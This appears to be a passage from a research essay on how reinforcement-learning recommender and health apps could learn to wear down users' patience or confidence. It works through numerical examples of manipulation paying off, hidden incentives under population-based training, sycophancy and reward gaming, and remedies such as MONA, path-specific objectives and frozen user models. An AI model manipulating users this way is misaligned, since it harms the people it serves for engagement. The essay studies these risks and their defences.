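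An intervention changes whether the pianist practises only when he has a certain number of passages left. Suppose his γ_user is 0.6, his p_user is 0.6, and an intervention can raise γ_user to 0.9 for a week. With one or two passages left, he practises without the intervention. With three or four left, he practises only if the agent intervenes, and with five or more he gives up either way. If his γ_user is normally 0.9, lowering it to 0.6 for a week stops him practising when he has three or four passages left and has no visible effect at any other time.

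### Acting on confidence

The agent in BMRL can't change the patient's confidence, because Nofshin and colleagues assume that he knows his true chance of progress. In the earlier model from *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the app can raise confidence (p_user), for instance by prompting the patient to look at graphs of his progress. It can also raise γ_user, make exercise less of a burden, or make quitting less attractive, perhaps with a "streak" that the patient would lose by quitting.

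Shin and colleagues found that when a patient is far from the goal, the best interventions make exercise more pleasant or quitting less pleasant. Closer to the goal, the app should raise γ_user for short-sighted and overconfident patients, and p_user for underconfident and farsighted ones.

In the last case, the app's best policy is to inflate the farsighted patient's confidence, even though it is already accurate. His γ_user is 0.9, and his p_user of 0.6 matches the true probability. If the intervention is as effective as the experiments assume, he briefly becomes certain of succeeding. The app earns 1 when he exercises and loses 1 when he doesn't, regardless of whether his beliefs are accurate. It also has no way to lower p_user, so it can't correct the overconfident patient.

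This example is mild, because the patient gets the exercise he needs and the effect disappears immediately. But even though the model was designed to help him, the agent distorts his belief only because doing so changes his behaviour in a way that earns reward.

### Effects that last one step

In both models an intervention changes the patient's next decision and then wears off. Shin and colleagues justify this by observing that, in their setting, an app's strongest detectable effect tends to be immediate and short-lived. They leave permanent and longer-lasting effects as an open question. Nofshin and colleagues justify it by arguing that delayed effects would make the agent's planning problem computationally much harder.

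This assumption matters more for manipulation than any other in the design. If the simulated user returns to the same state at the start of every week, an agent can't have lasting effects on him. It can't wear down his patience over months, however far ahead it plans.

The interventions are also all meant to raise γ_user. Nofshin and colleagues do consider "negative effect worlds", where an intervention backfires and lowers it. They prove that the best policy is then never to use that intervention, just as if it had no effect. Lowering γ_user makes the patient less likely to reach the goal, and each use of the intervention also reduces the agent's reward. The proof assumes that the agent is rewarded for the patient's recovery, so it doesn't apply to an agent that gets more reward when he skips.

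The most recent version keeps both assumptions. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, simulate people who discount hyperbolically, with an agent that can make them more farsighted for one step or do nothing. They add distractors, such as television, that are worth less than the goal but may be closer. They treat a missed intervention as worse than an unnecessary one, which only annoys the user. That ranking is sensible when effects last one step, but it would need rethinking if every unnecessary intervention had a lasting effect.

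Nofshin and colleagues warn that designers must ensure the agent does not manipulate people. They would use BMRL only for people who already have a long-term goal, and would forbid the agent to change that goal. This rule would not stop an agent from lowering γ_user. The man would still want to play at the wedding just as much, but the wedding would have less influence on what he did tonight.

### Two edits that make manipulation possible

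The first edit is to reward the agent for engagement instead of progress towards the user's goal. If the pianist spends each week either practising or watching videos, the designer only has to reverse the sign of Shin's reward, so that the agent gets +1 when he watches and −1 when he practises.

The second edit is to let changes in a trait carry over. Let γ₀ be the man's usual discount factor, *z*(*t*) the distance from it in week *t*, and *e*(*t*) the effect of that week's clips. Then

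γ_user = γ₀ + *z*(*t*), where *z*(*t*) = (1 − *r*)*z*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*),

with γ_user kept between 0 and 1. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of any earlier change that disappears each week. A rate of 1 gives the one-step effects of BMRL, and a rate of 0 makes every change permanent. Confidence can have an equation of the same form with its own recovery rate.

Suppose γ₀ is 0.9 and each week of clips lowers it by 0.02, which is too little to notice:

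| Recovery rate (*r*) | γ_user after many weeks of clips | Time to regain half the loss once the clips stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | Fully recovered the next week |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1 week |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | About 7 weeks |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | About 14 weeks |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

The clips have the same strength in every row. With a recovery rate of 0.1, ten weeks of clips bring γ_user below about 0.78, the level at which the pianist gives up if he has three passages left. With a rate of 0.5 or more, the clips never bring it that low. Whether slow manipulation works in a simulation can therefore depend on the recovery rate, which nobody has measured for an app's effect on patience.

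No published study appears to make both edits. They extend BMRL, so conclusions drawn from them are inferences about a modified model, not findings by Nofshin or Shin.

The second edit also changes what the agent's state must include. Two men may have reached the same passage and practised last week, yet one has a γ_user of 0.9 and the other's has been lowered to 0.7. They will behave differently, but the original state doesn't distinguish them, so the problem is no longer Markov. Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, solve the same problem for treatments such as long-acting insulin, which keep working after the decision to give them. They use an equation like the one above and prove that adding the leftover effect to the agent's state makes the problem Markov again.

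No sensor can measure a person's leftover impatience. But the leftover effect is a sum of past interventions, each reduced according to its age, so an agent that knew the recovery rate and the strength of each clip could calculate it from its own records. An agent that didn't know them would face a partially observable MDP, where it must estimate part of the state from what it observes. Nofshin and colleagues set out to avoid this complication.

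A single recovery rate is still a crude model because it assumes that the man's patience would have stayed at γ₀ if he had never opened the app. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, argue that a person should be compared with the path they would otherwise have followed, which may also change over time. They discuss an experiment in which a personalised AI dialogue initially corrected more misconceptions about psychology than a textbook passage did. Two months later, both the dialogue and textbook groups were still ahead of people who had a neutral chat. Such gaps can shrink because the treated group slips back or because the comparison group catches up, but *r* describes only the first kind of change.

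A designer who models confidence must also decide how p_user recovers. It could return to its old value, move towards the true probability, or move only when the user practises and sees the results. The last option seems the most realistic, and it is the only one in which a loss of confidence can persist after the user stops practising. Building in automatic recovery rules out such a lasting loss before training starts.

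### Other ways to make a user changeable

Other researchers have built simulated users who change over time, but what changes is usually something other than patience or confidence.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes can change. It represents each user's taste as a direction, like a compass bearing, and starts a group of users near 130°. At each step the recommender offers a selection of items, the user picks one, and the user's taste may move towards whatever they expect the recommender to keep supplying. The recommender observes the picks but not the tastes. A shift can last because nothing in the simulation pulls a taste back to where it started.

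The simulator also makes users' choices less random around 80° and 270°. Predictable users are easier to satisfy, so the recommender can get more engagement by moving users there. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Their simulator can show that such a system will find these opportunities, but not how often they exist on real platforms.

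*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) describes a simulator in which planning ahead has nearly the opposite effect. Its recommender chooses between "Choc", which is more tempting, and "Kale", which is better for the user. Each Kale item adds 1 to a running total, each Choc item subtracts 1, and older items count for less. The higher the total, the more satisfied the user is and the more they engage later. An agent that maximises only immediate engagement always serves Choc. An agent that plans further ahead serves Kale to dissatisfied users and returns to Choc once satisfaction is high enough.

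Planning ahead gives an agent more to gain from manipulation in the first simulator, but in the second it leads the agent to treat users better, at least until they are satisfied. This difference comes from the designers' assumptions about how content affects later engagement. In a related choice, *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users who lose interest during long stretches of use, which gives a platform a commercial reason to let them rest.

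*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dual-system user, who has a habitual system that repeats previously rewarded actions and a goal-directed system that plans. A fixed weight determines how much each system contributes to a decision. Unlike the patients in BMRL, this user learns, so a recommender can change the user's habits by changing what the user experiences. It can't make the user inherently more impulsive, because the experimenters set the weight.

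The experimenters decide how dangerous the platform is. A user who starts a short session has a 50% chance of drifting into a long one, which can lead to harmful after-effects. The experimenters also define three groups of users by how much of the content is addictive for them, so some of the difference between the groups' outcomes is built in. The recommender is a bandit, a simple learner that tracks which items users accept and doesn't plan ahead. It can encourage a habit by accident, but it can't give up engagement today to build a habit that increases engagement later.

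Karine and Marlin (2024), in *StepCountJITAI*, simulate someone whose phone sends him messages encouraging him to walk. (A JITAI is a "just-in-time adaptive intervention".) Each day the agent sends nothing, a generic message, or a message tailored to one of two contexts, such as being stressed or not, and it may get the context wrong. Its reward is the number of steps he takes. Two variables carry over from day to day:

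- Habituation, *h*, is how used he has become to the messages. By default it rises by 0.05 with each message, up to a maximum of 1, and falls by a tenth on a day without one. A well-aimed message adds 200(1 − *h*) steps and a generic one adds 50(1 − *h*).
- Disengagement risk rises by 0.4 after a message for the wrong context and falls by a tenth after a generic or well-aimed one. If it passes a threshold, he leaves and the agent earns nothing more.

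Without random variation, an agent that messages the simulated user every day makes its messages worthless within 20 days. If it messages every other day, habituation settles at about 0.5 after each message, so the messages keep about half their effect. The agent can therefore earn more reward by holding back some messages. Karine and Marlin found that reinforcement-learning agents earned up to about 3,000 per episode, compared with about 1,500 for Thompson sampling, a simpler method that in its standard form ignores the later consequences of its actions.

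StepCountJITAI has no variable for patience or for belief in one's own abilities. Its reward is also roughly what users want, so an agent gains little by working against them. Small settings can also matter. *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (2025) reuses the underlying simulator for 50-day trials but sets the disengagement threshold above 1. Disengagement risk can't exceed 1, so no simulated participant ever quits, whatever the agent does.

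Researchers now also use language models to play the user, so they don't have to write equations, but they can't be sure of changing only one trait at a time. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulators in which one trait should control only how long a user browses, and finds that it also affects what the user likes. If a researcher told such a simulated user to be less patient and the user watched more videos, the user's tastes might have changed too.

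### What the designer decides before training

Someone who made the two edits to BMRL would still have several details to settle, and each would fix part of the result in advance:

| Design choice | Result it builds in |
|---|---|
| The agent can only raise γ_user | It can't make anyone short-sighted, whatever its reward |
| Interventions cost nothing | An agent with nothing to gain may still change traits, because it has no reason not to |
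| Interventions are expensive | The agent leaves users alone unless the gain is large |
| The user can't leave | Wearing him out carries no risk for the agent |
| The agent's reward stops when the user reaches his goal | His success costs the agent money, even if his traits never change |
| Episodes are short | Slow changes don't have time to pay off |

The hardest design choice may be whether to separate tempting a user from changing him. In BMRL, raising γ_user is a separate action. If a simulated video app had an action that only lowered γ_user, an agent that kept taking it despite a reward penalty would almost certainly be doing so because impatient users brought it more reward. Real clips don't separate the two effects. If the clip that holds a user's attention tonight also makes him slightly less patient, his patience will fall even if the agent is maximizing only tonight's viewing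 time. A simulator that combines the effects is more realistic, but a fall in γ_user is then much weaker evidence of why the agent chose those clips.

Designers can at least check how much their conclusions depend on such choices. Mguni and colleagues vary how long effects persist in a simulated movement task to test whether their method becomes more useful as effects last longer. A researcher studying manipulation could similarly vary the recovery rate and report the value at which an agent starts to wear its users down.

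## When does maximising engagement make manipulation pay?

An agent that can change its user will tend to learn to do so only if the change increases its reward. That depends partly on how much longer an impatient user watches and how many sessions it takes to make a user impatient. Researchers usually begin with the simpler check of whether the agent's actions can affect its reward through the user at all.

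### The path through the user

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) represents a recommender as a causal influence diagram, which has a symbol for each decision, reward and other variable, and arrows from causes to effects. In the simplest version, which contains only what the recommender records, a recommendation changes the record of recent clicks, and that record determines the reward.

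Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this version of the diagram leaves out the user. Two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice likes politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their click records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for anything about a user that affects clicks but isn't in the record. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the later value of that variable, since what people read and watch can change their interests.

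Recommendations can now affect reward in two ways. The app may simply show a clip that the man at the piano enjoys, so he watches it. That is what the designers intended. But there is also a path that runs

recommendation → hidden trait → later clicks → reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the hidden variable to represent interests, opinions and beliefs. It could represent patience and confidence instead, because both affect later behaviour and neither appears in a record of clicks, but this is an inference from their work.

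A trait on such a path may be subject to an instrumental control incentive, a term from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021). *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020), an earlier paper by much the same group, defines the incentive through a thought experiment. The agent follows an optimal policy, but the trait is given the value it would have had if the agent had acted differently, and everything else is left alone. The agent has a control incentive on the trait if, whichever optimal policy it follows, this change alters its expected reward in at least one situation that can arise.

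Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram is compatible with a control incentive on a trait exactly when a path runs from the decision, through the trait, to the reward. "Compatible" means only that some set of numbers would give the agent an incentive. Because a diagram contains no numbers, it can rule an incentive out, but it cannot show that a particular app has one or how strong it is.

Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore require more than a path. They call user tampering "learnable" for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the hidden variable at some point, meaning that it can change the variable and the change would raise its expected reward. This condition is necessary for an agent to learn tampering, but not sufficient, because the agent may never discover that tampering works. They use a separate definition for tampering that an agent has actually learned,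 based on comparison with a counterfactual policy.

### A worked example

The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the tipping point, which comes from the formula for the value of carrying on.

The man has three passages left to master, a γ_user of 0.9 and a p_user of 0.6. He gives up the piano once γ_user falls below about 0.78. For simplicity, suppose he stays at three passages however much he practises. In each session the agent serves either neutral content, which gives it a reward of 0.3, or manipulative content, which gives it 0.1 and permanently lowers γ_user by 0.05. After he quits the piano, his evenings are free and every session gives the agent a reward of 1, whatever it serves.

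| Session | γ_user after manipulative content | Total reward with manipulation | Total reward with neutral content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 (gives up) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 7.3 | 3.0 |

Three manipulative sessions are enough. Manipulation puts the agent behind until the fourth session, but over ten sessions it earns 7.3 against 3.0.

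To test for a control incentive, suppose the agent serves the first manipulative clip but the man's patience stays where neutral content would have left it. The agent then needs a fourth manipulative session, and its total falls from 7.3 to 6.4, so it has a control incentive on γ_user. If the man were going to delete the app after three sessions, the best policy would be to serve neutral content throughout, and a small loss of patience would not change the total. The agent would then have no control incentive, although the diagram would be the same.

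An agent with an endless horizon and a discount factor γ (here γ_agent) does better by manipulating if

0.1(1 + γ + γ²) + γ³/(1 − γ) > 0.3/(1 − γ).

This simplifies to γ³ > 2/9, so γ_agent has to exceed about 0.61. The agent need not be far-sighted, since it can meet this condition while giving a reward three sessions away less than a quarter of its full weight. Slower manipulation requires a higher γ_agent. If each clip lowered γ_user by only 0.01, the man would give up after thirteen sessions, and γ_agent would have to exceed about 0.89.

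Recovery between sessions can remove the incentive to manipulate. If the man regains half of any lost patience between sessions, γ_user falls towards 0.80 but never below it. He therefore keeps practising, the agent keeps earning 0.1 instead of 0.3, and manipulation isn't worthwhile at any value of γ_agent. With these numbers, the incentive disappears once the recovery rate is above about 0.4.

The number of manipulative sessions it would take to make him give up also depends on how much he has left to learn. It would take one session with four passages left, seven with two left, and fifteen with one left.

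An agent may never manipulate users even when it could learn to and would get more reward by doing so. One reason is that it first has to discover the strategy by chance. Suppose it serves neutral content by default and tries manipulative content at random in one session out of ten. Only about 5% of ten-session runs would then contain three manipulative sessions with time left to benefit from them. If it tried manipulative content in one session out of a hundred, about one run in 12,000 would.

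### Confidence can move either way

An agent that competes with the piano for the man's evenings gains by lowering his confidence. With a γ_user of 0.9, he gives up the piano once p_user falls below about 0.43. If the manipulative clips showed child prodigies, and each one lowered p_user by 0.06 without changing his patience, three sessions would bring p_user from 0.6 to 0.42. The agent would receive the same reward as before.

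An agent that sells something may gain by raising the user's confidence. Suppose the app offers a bet that costs 1, pays 10 and wins 5% of the time. A user who thinks his chance of winning is p_user expects to gain 10p_user − 1, so he takes the bet if p_user exceeds 0.1. If his estimate were accurate, at 0.05, he would refuse. The agent has to more than double that estimate to sell the bet, and the user then loses an average of 0.5 each time he takes it. His patience doesn't affect the decision because the result is immediate.

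*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a similar case in mobile games, citing a patent. The game matches a new player against a more skilled one who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, decides that the item made the difference and buys it. He now expects the item to help him more than he did before, and he may also have less confidence in his own skill.

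One app could therefore lower a user's confidence about his goals elsewhere and raise it about whatever the app sells. Averaging the two might show no change. The agent may also have to keep restoring his optimism about the bet, because experience can correct overconfidence more easily than underconfidence.

### An incentive that the learner ignores

An incentive can exist without affecting what an agent learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. A present incentive is "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to behave that way more often than chance, and "hidden" if it would not. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it does behave that way. In the worked example, the incentive to wear down the man's patience is present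 but hidden from an agent that optimises only for the current session.

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests of whether designers can rely on such an incentive staying hidden. In both, a learner can do better over time by changing the conditions it will face later. In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, predicting above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step, so a worse prediction now makes a better one possible later.

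The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent's discount factor to 0, so it should defect every time, and they counted cooperation as failure. Cooperation here means giving up reward now to improve later conditions, which is not necessarily benign. The piano app does this when it takes 0.1 a session instead of 0.3.

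Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Failures became common when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still optimises only its current reward, but the method ranks learners by their reward at the end of the interval, which depends on what they did earlier. A learner that happens to have cooperated faces better conditions at the end, so it scores well and is copied. Larger populations failed more often because they were more likely to include an unusual learner. Shorter intervals also led to more failures because they allowed more rounds of copying.

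A company could do the same to the piano app without designing it to plan ahead. Suppose it runs twenty versions that each maximise only viewing in the current session, and keeps the ones with the most viewing in the tenth session. A version that has served three manipulative clips by accident scores 1 in that session, and the others score 0.3. This is an inference from a toy test, but it suggests how engineers who keep the best-earning versions could select for slow manipulation.

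The longer view is only part of the explanation, because population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suspected that it was picking up a correlation as well. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperators tend to find themselves in good conditions. They tested the two explanations separately:

- An outer learner that maximised total reward over the interval, used in place of population-based training, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.
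- Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, with a discount factor of 0 and no outer learner. An agent that usually repeats itself is mainly comparing cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, with defection after defection, which earns −0.5.

The Q-learning failures needed a contrived start, including an artificial memory of a bad defection. Without it, the agent always learned to defect.

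Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this with "context swapping", which rotates the learners through copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward to improve its conditions, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was small populations with one-step intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

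In Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news recommender, showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit the opportunity to change their audience. Context swapping made no noticeable difference to these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it does not suit this setting, because the copies of the environment diverge and a good recommender for one audience may be a poor one for another.

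The simulation has the drift built in, so the result concerns how a training method can speed it up. The simulated users also drift in their interests and loyalty, not in their patience or confidence. Still, the general lesson for designers seems to be that an agent's discount factor alone does not determine how far ahead the whole training process optimises.

### Shortening the agent's horizon

The simplest way to remove the incentive is to stop the agent planning ahead. In the worked example, an agent with γ_agent below 0.61 sticks to neutral content.

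Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find that a short horizon can help in two ways. It rules out influence that takes more steps than the agent considers, and it can make the agent lose more reward by influencing the user than it gains. They also consider cases where a single action changes the user irreversibly and lets the agent get a higher average reward than it ever could from the unchanged user. They prove that every optimal policy then influences the user if the horizon is long enough. The piano example is much like this, with an average reward of 1 after the change and 0.3 before it. If the user can recover, the change is not irreversible and the result does not apply, so a far-sighted agent may still leave a resilient user alone.

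A short horizon can also make things worse, as it did in the simulator with Choc and Kale. Carroll and colleagues describe an agent that looks one step ahead and always serves clickbait, although this erodes the user's trust. They conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep the benefits of foresight without rewarding the agent for what happens later. Their agent maximises only its reward for the current step, but that reward includes an overseer's score for how useful the action looks for the future. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no control incentive on any later state or reward, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has one on all of them. For the piano app, an overseer might judge whether a clip is likely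 to leave the man glad that he watched it, and the app would get no reward for how much he watches next month.

The overseer must not base the score on what happens after the action. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, agents could again learn to game the reward over several steps. Their tests involved writing code, reviewing loan applications and moving blocks in front of a camera, and none included a user whose traits could change. They also expect some loss of performance, because the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. In early 2025 they did not recommend the method for existing systems.

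MONA does not prevent an agent from gaming its reward in a single step. The paper's example is sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they already believe. This limits MONA's use against distorted confidence, because a flattering reply can earn approval and inflate p_user in the same step, and the agent's horizon cannot be made shorter than one step.

### Giving no credit for changing the user

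*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) doesn't limit how far ahead the agent plans, but changes what it gets credit for. The method is for "delicate" parts of the world, which designers find hard to specify a reward for and which deliberate action can easily harm. Users' patience seems to be one of these. It would be strange for the designer of a video app to decide how patient its users ought to be, and the designer may not want the app to have any incentive to influence their patience.

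The designer chooses a default action, such as serving neutral content, and estimates how the delicate trait would develop under it. The agent then scores each possible action as if the trait had developed that way, while everything else responds to the action as usual. If *a* is the action, *ā* the default and *Z* the trait, an ordinary agent maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ), where *Z*ₐ is the trait as it would be after *a*, while a path-specific agent maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*_*ā*).

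In the worked example, the default keeps γ_user at 0.9, so the agent gets no credit for the evenings that the man frees up by quitting the piano. Three manipulative sessions followed by seven neutral ones would score 3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.3, or 2.4. Ten neutral sessions would score 3.0, so the agent has no incentive to manipulate him.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1. A short route along a river would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. A path-specific agent scores the short route as though the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If one of its occasional random actions knocks the person in, it then takes the short route. It responds to where the person is but has no incentive to move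 them. Similarly, a path-specific video app would adapt to a man who had become impatient for reasons unrelated to the app, but would have no incentive to help him regain his patience.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tried the method on the news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty. Interests still drifted, but less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Some drift remained because users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender therefore reinforces their tastes without any incentive to do so, and even random recommendations cause some drift. The researchers also tested context swapping, which slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

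The method therefore protects users only if the trait is "stable", meaning that actions which don't aim to change it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable but manipulable trait to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are used to influences from many directions. Patience might be less stable if most apps on a phone offer the same quick payoffs. We can't assume that patience is stable, because people dispute whether ordinary, entertaining clips wear it down.

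A designer would also struggle to calculate the score for real people. In a simulation, the designer can rerun events with the trait held on its default course. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that, with real users, experiments can't identify such effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. The designer would also have to decide which traits count as delicate and observe them, at least in part.

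### Rewarding predictions from a frozen user model

Everitt and colleagues proposed a simpler version of the same idea. The agent earns reward for the clicks predicted by a model of the user as he was before the agent influenced him. In the piano app, the model would describe a man who still practises and has a γ_user of 0.9. It would predict 0.1 for a manipulative clip no matter how many he had already seen, so the agent would gain nothing by making him impatient.

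A reader's comment under Armstrong and Gorman's essay gives a case in which this works. A site suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves as soon as he doesn't click on one. He has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. He has only a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but if he does, he is hooked and clicks on every panda post after it. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so an ordinary agent that plans ahead chooses pandas, whereas an agent that predicts clicks from the user's original tastes chooses cats.

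Kasirzadeh and Evans reached frozen models differently, through research on remedies for reward tampering, where a system interferes with the rule that scores it. Most of these remedies don't apply to recommenders, because a recommender changes the user and not the scoring rule. A minute watched still earns a point. They thought a frozen model could work in principle, but doubted that anyone knew how to build a good enough one. If a user develops an interest in politics for reasons of his own, a system with an outdated model of him will keep failing to recommend political content.

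Freezing the model can also hold a user back. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the start, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them. If a designer froze a model of the man during an impatient month, the app would likewise keep choosing clips to suit his impatience. An alternative is to let the model change as the user would have changed without the agent. But then the agent isn't rewarded for helping people improve more than they would have without it, and it can still influence them in undesirable ways. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including these two, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or made the agent impractically cautious.

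The model's training data can bring the incentive back. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that developers commonly train such models on past clicks. If recommendations had affected those users differently, the clicks would have been different, and so would the model and the agent's policy, so the agent is still adapting to how its recommendations influence people. For example, a model updated each month with data from users who had already lost patience could learn that a run of manipulative clips leads to long sessions. Everitt and colleagues' diagram looks the same whether or not the model was trained this way, so *Discovering Agents* questions how far anyone can rely on such diagrams alone.

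Armstrong and Gorman found a problem that remains even with a carefully built model. In their mobile game example, the designers now want to predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. The player starts out believing, correctly, that a longsword and a flashy mace are equally good. After losing to an opponent with the mace, he overrates it, but he has also learned something about how to fight with one. Nobody who has played that match has the new knowledge and the old ranking, so there is no data on what such a player would buy. The model's predictions may therefore depend on his new knowledge instead of his new ranking. If so, putting back the old ranking doesn't change the predictions, and the agent keeps pushing the mace.

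The same problem arises with patience. Weeks of quick clips would change both the man's γ_user and his recent viewing history. A model that resets γ_user to 0.9 but still uses that history could predict long sessions, because the history reflects his lost patience. A designer would have to reset everything that carries information about the trait, which might leave the app with little to base its recommendations on.

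In a reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the researchers who proposed the method agreed that a trait is not safe from influence just because the agent has no control incentive on it. They had added "instrumental" to "control incentive" partly to make clear that the term excludes side effects. Armstrong answered that the problem went beyond side effects, because an agent could learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the trait on purpose.

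### When the most engaging clip also does the damage

All three remedies fail if the worked example changes slightly. Suppose manipulative content earns an immediate reward of 0.4 instead of 0.1, while neutral content still earns 0.3. An agent that considers only the current session now chooses manipulative content. So does a path-specific agent, because 0.4 is more than 0.3 even if γ_user stays at 0.9, and so does an agent that learns from a frozen model. The man gives up the piano after three sessions. His patience declines just as quickly, even though none of these agents' objectives rewards the decline.

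Real clips may well combine temptation and harm in this way. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that optimises immediate enjoyment, serves more and more short, stimulating content and may shorten attention spans as a side effect. The paper proposes limiting how far users' preferences shift, whatever the agent's incentives are. The designer measures the shift against how the preferences would have developed under a baseline policy, then caps it at each step and in total.

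If designers limited changes to γ_user in this way, a maximum change of 0.05 per session would not help the man, because he would still give up after three sessions. A maximum total change of 0.1 would keep γ_user at 0.80 or above, so he would carry on practising. But if he had four passages left to learn instead of three, he would give up when γ_user reached 0.85, after only half the allowed change.

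## What have agents learned to do to simulated users?

No published study appears to have trained an agent for engagement on users whose patience and confidence it could durably change. The closest models include both traits, but Ankile and colleagues keep them fixed, and *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* lets an app raise either one only for a single step, to get a patient to exercise. The evidence on learned manipulation comes from agents that changed or took advantage of something else, such as users' political leanings, viewing habits or willingness to approve of bad advice. How much each result suggests about patience and confidence depends on how closely those traits resemble what the agent acted on.

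### A recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their idea of user tampering on a small simulated news service. In each episode, a recommender offers one user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns 1 for every click. Each user starts with a hidden probability of clicking on articles from each source:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
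|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The recommender sees only how many articles it has offered from each source and how many of them the user has clicked.

The simulated users' preferences change according to one rule. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulator multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. The probability is capped at 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way. Nothing reverses the change during the episode. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research on social media, which found that exposure to opposing views can entrench people in their own.

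To see why this rule tempts a recommender, suppose the factor is always 1.1 (an invented figure) and the user is the strong left-winger. The recommender offers some right-wing articles first and only left-wing ones after that:

| Right-wing articles offered first | Probability of then clicking a left-wing article | Expected clicks in 30 articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 14.7 |
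| 5 | 0.64 | 16.6 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 16.0 |

As in the piano app example, the agent gives up some reward early to get more later. The later reward counts in full, even though the agent changed the user's tastes to get it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender that adds up engagement scores each step by the user's tastes at that step, so a click from a polarised user counts as much as a click from the same user before the change.

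Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with Q-learning and a γ_agent of 0.999, picking one of the five users at random for each episode. They avoided deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network and is more practical for large platforms, because only the simpler version provably converges on the best policy. A deep Q-learning recommender might have settled on a good, safe policy even though manipulation would have earned more reward.

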